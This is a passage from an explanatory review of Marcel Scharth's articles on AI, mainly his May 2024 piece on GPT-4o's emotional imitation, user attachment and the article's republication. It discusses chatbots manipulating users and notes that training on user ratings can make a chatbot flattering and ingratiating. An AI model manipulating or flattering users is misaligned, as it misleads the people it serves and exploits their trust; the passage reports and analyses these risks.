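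These experiments mostly used smaller open models and may not apply to the best current ones, but they suggest that a reader shouldn't treat pages of plausible steps as the confidence indicator Scharth wanted in 2022. Reasoning models have made AI far more reliable on problems with checkable answers. The wider question of truthfulness that Scharth left open in 2023 remains unresolved.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

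Scharth's article on GPT-4o, OpenAI's next major release, shifted from what AI can do to how it affects its users. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation in nearly real time and respond to input from a phone's camera. In OpenAI's demonstrations, it joked, giggled, flirted and sang. In *ChatGPT is now better than ever at faking human emotion and behaviour*, Scharth (2024) called it "another leap forward" but asked whether a product built around personality and engagement would serve its users' interests.

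Scharth cited studies that found people trust and cooperate more with chatbots that show social intelligence and personality, and that chatbots can improve learning and motivation. He also noted that some commentators feared users would become too attached, or that a one-sided relationship would hurt them emotionally. He illustrated the danger with the 2013 film *Her*, in which a lonely man becomes deeply attached to an AI system called Samantha, though he did not think GPT-4o was seriously comparable to her. He argued that better imitation of emotion makes deep attachment more likely, and that this could lead to over-reliance, manipulation and harm.

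A pupil who trusts a friendly tutor may work harder, but will also be slower to notice when the tutor is wrong. Extra trust is only good for people if the system deserves it, and a warm voice is not evidence that it does.

Scharth mentions attachment and manipulation together, but they are separate risks. People can become attached to a chatbot that never tries to change their minds, and even a charmless chatbot can persuade people with many arguments. Making chatbots colder would therefore reduce attachment more than manipulation. Scharth wrote in the week of the launch, with little evidence beyond company demonstrations, so he could explain how harm might arise but not how common it would be.

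His articles also suggest a concern he did not spell out, which is that the user feedback he favoured as a remedy in the first could contribute to the problem he described in the third. In 2022 he expected ChatGPT to decline harmful requests more often as users gave more feedback. But users also reward answers that flatter or agree with them, so a company that trains its model on their ratings may make its chatbot more ingratiating without intending to.

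Scharth argued that society needs "some system or framework" to keep AI tools in line with public values and priorities. This aim is broader than the one he had praised in ChatGPT, which was to give helpful answers and refuse bad requests. A chatbot can please each of its users and still be bad for the public, for instance if millions of people come to rely on it for company. He did not say who should run the framework, what it should forbid or how to measure whether it worked, so his proposal offers little to test. He did acknowledge part of the difficulty, writing that human psychological needs are hard to define and measure.

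Scharth was more accurate about where the products were going. Google had shown its Project Astra assistant a day after GPT-4o, and in a promotional video it helped a user find her glasses in a busy office. Scharth saw in the two launches the possibility of virtual assistants that could plan and carry out complex tasks for people. According to Quanta Magazine, such systems have transformed software engineering since autumn 2025.

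The GPT-4o article appeared on several other sites, sometimes under a different title. TechCentral, a South African technology site, published it on 18 May 2024 as *GPT-4o is a stunning leap forward in AI*. That headline is more enthusiastic than the text, in which Scharth reports critics' view that GPT-4o was only slightly better than its competitors at handling text. Editors usually write headlines, so this one is weak evidence of his opinion. PsyPost, a psychology news site, kept the original title when it reprinted the article in June. The University of Sydney republished all three of his articles, and ZME Science reprinted the one on GPT-4 under the Creative Commons licence that The Conversation offers. Open Forum, an Australian discussion site, also published his "GPT-4 everyone" on 17 March 2023, which is probably the GPT-4 article with a new title.

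Scharth's known articles on AI date from December 2022 to May 2024, four months before OpenAI released o1. None is about reasoning models.
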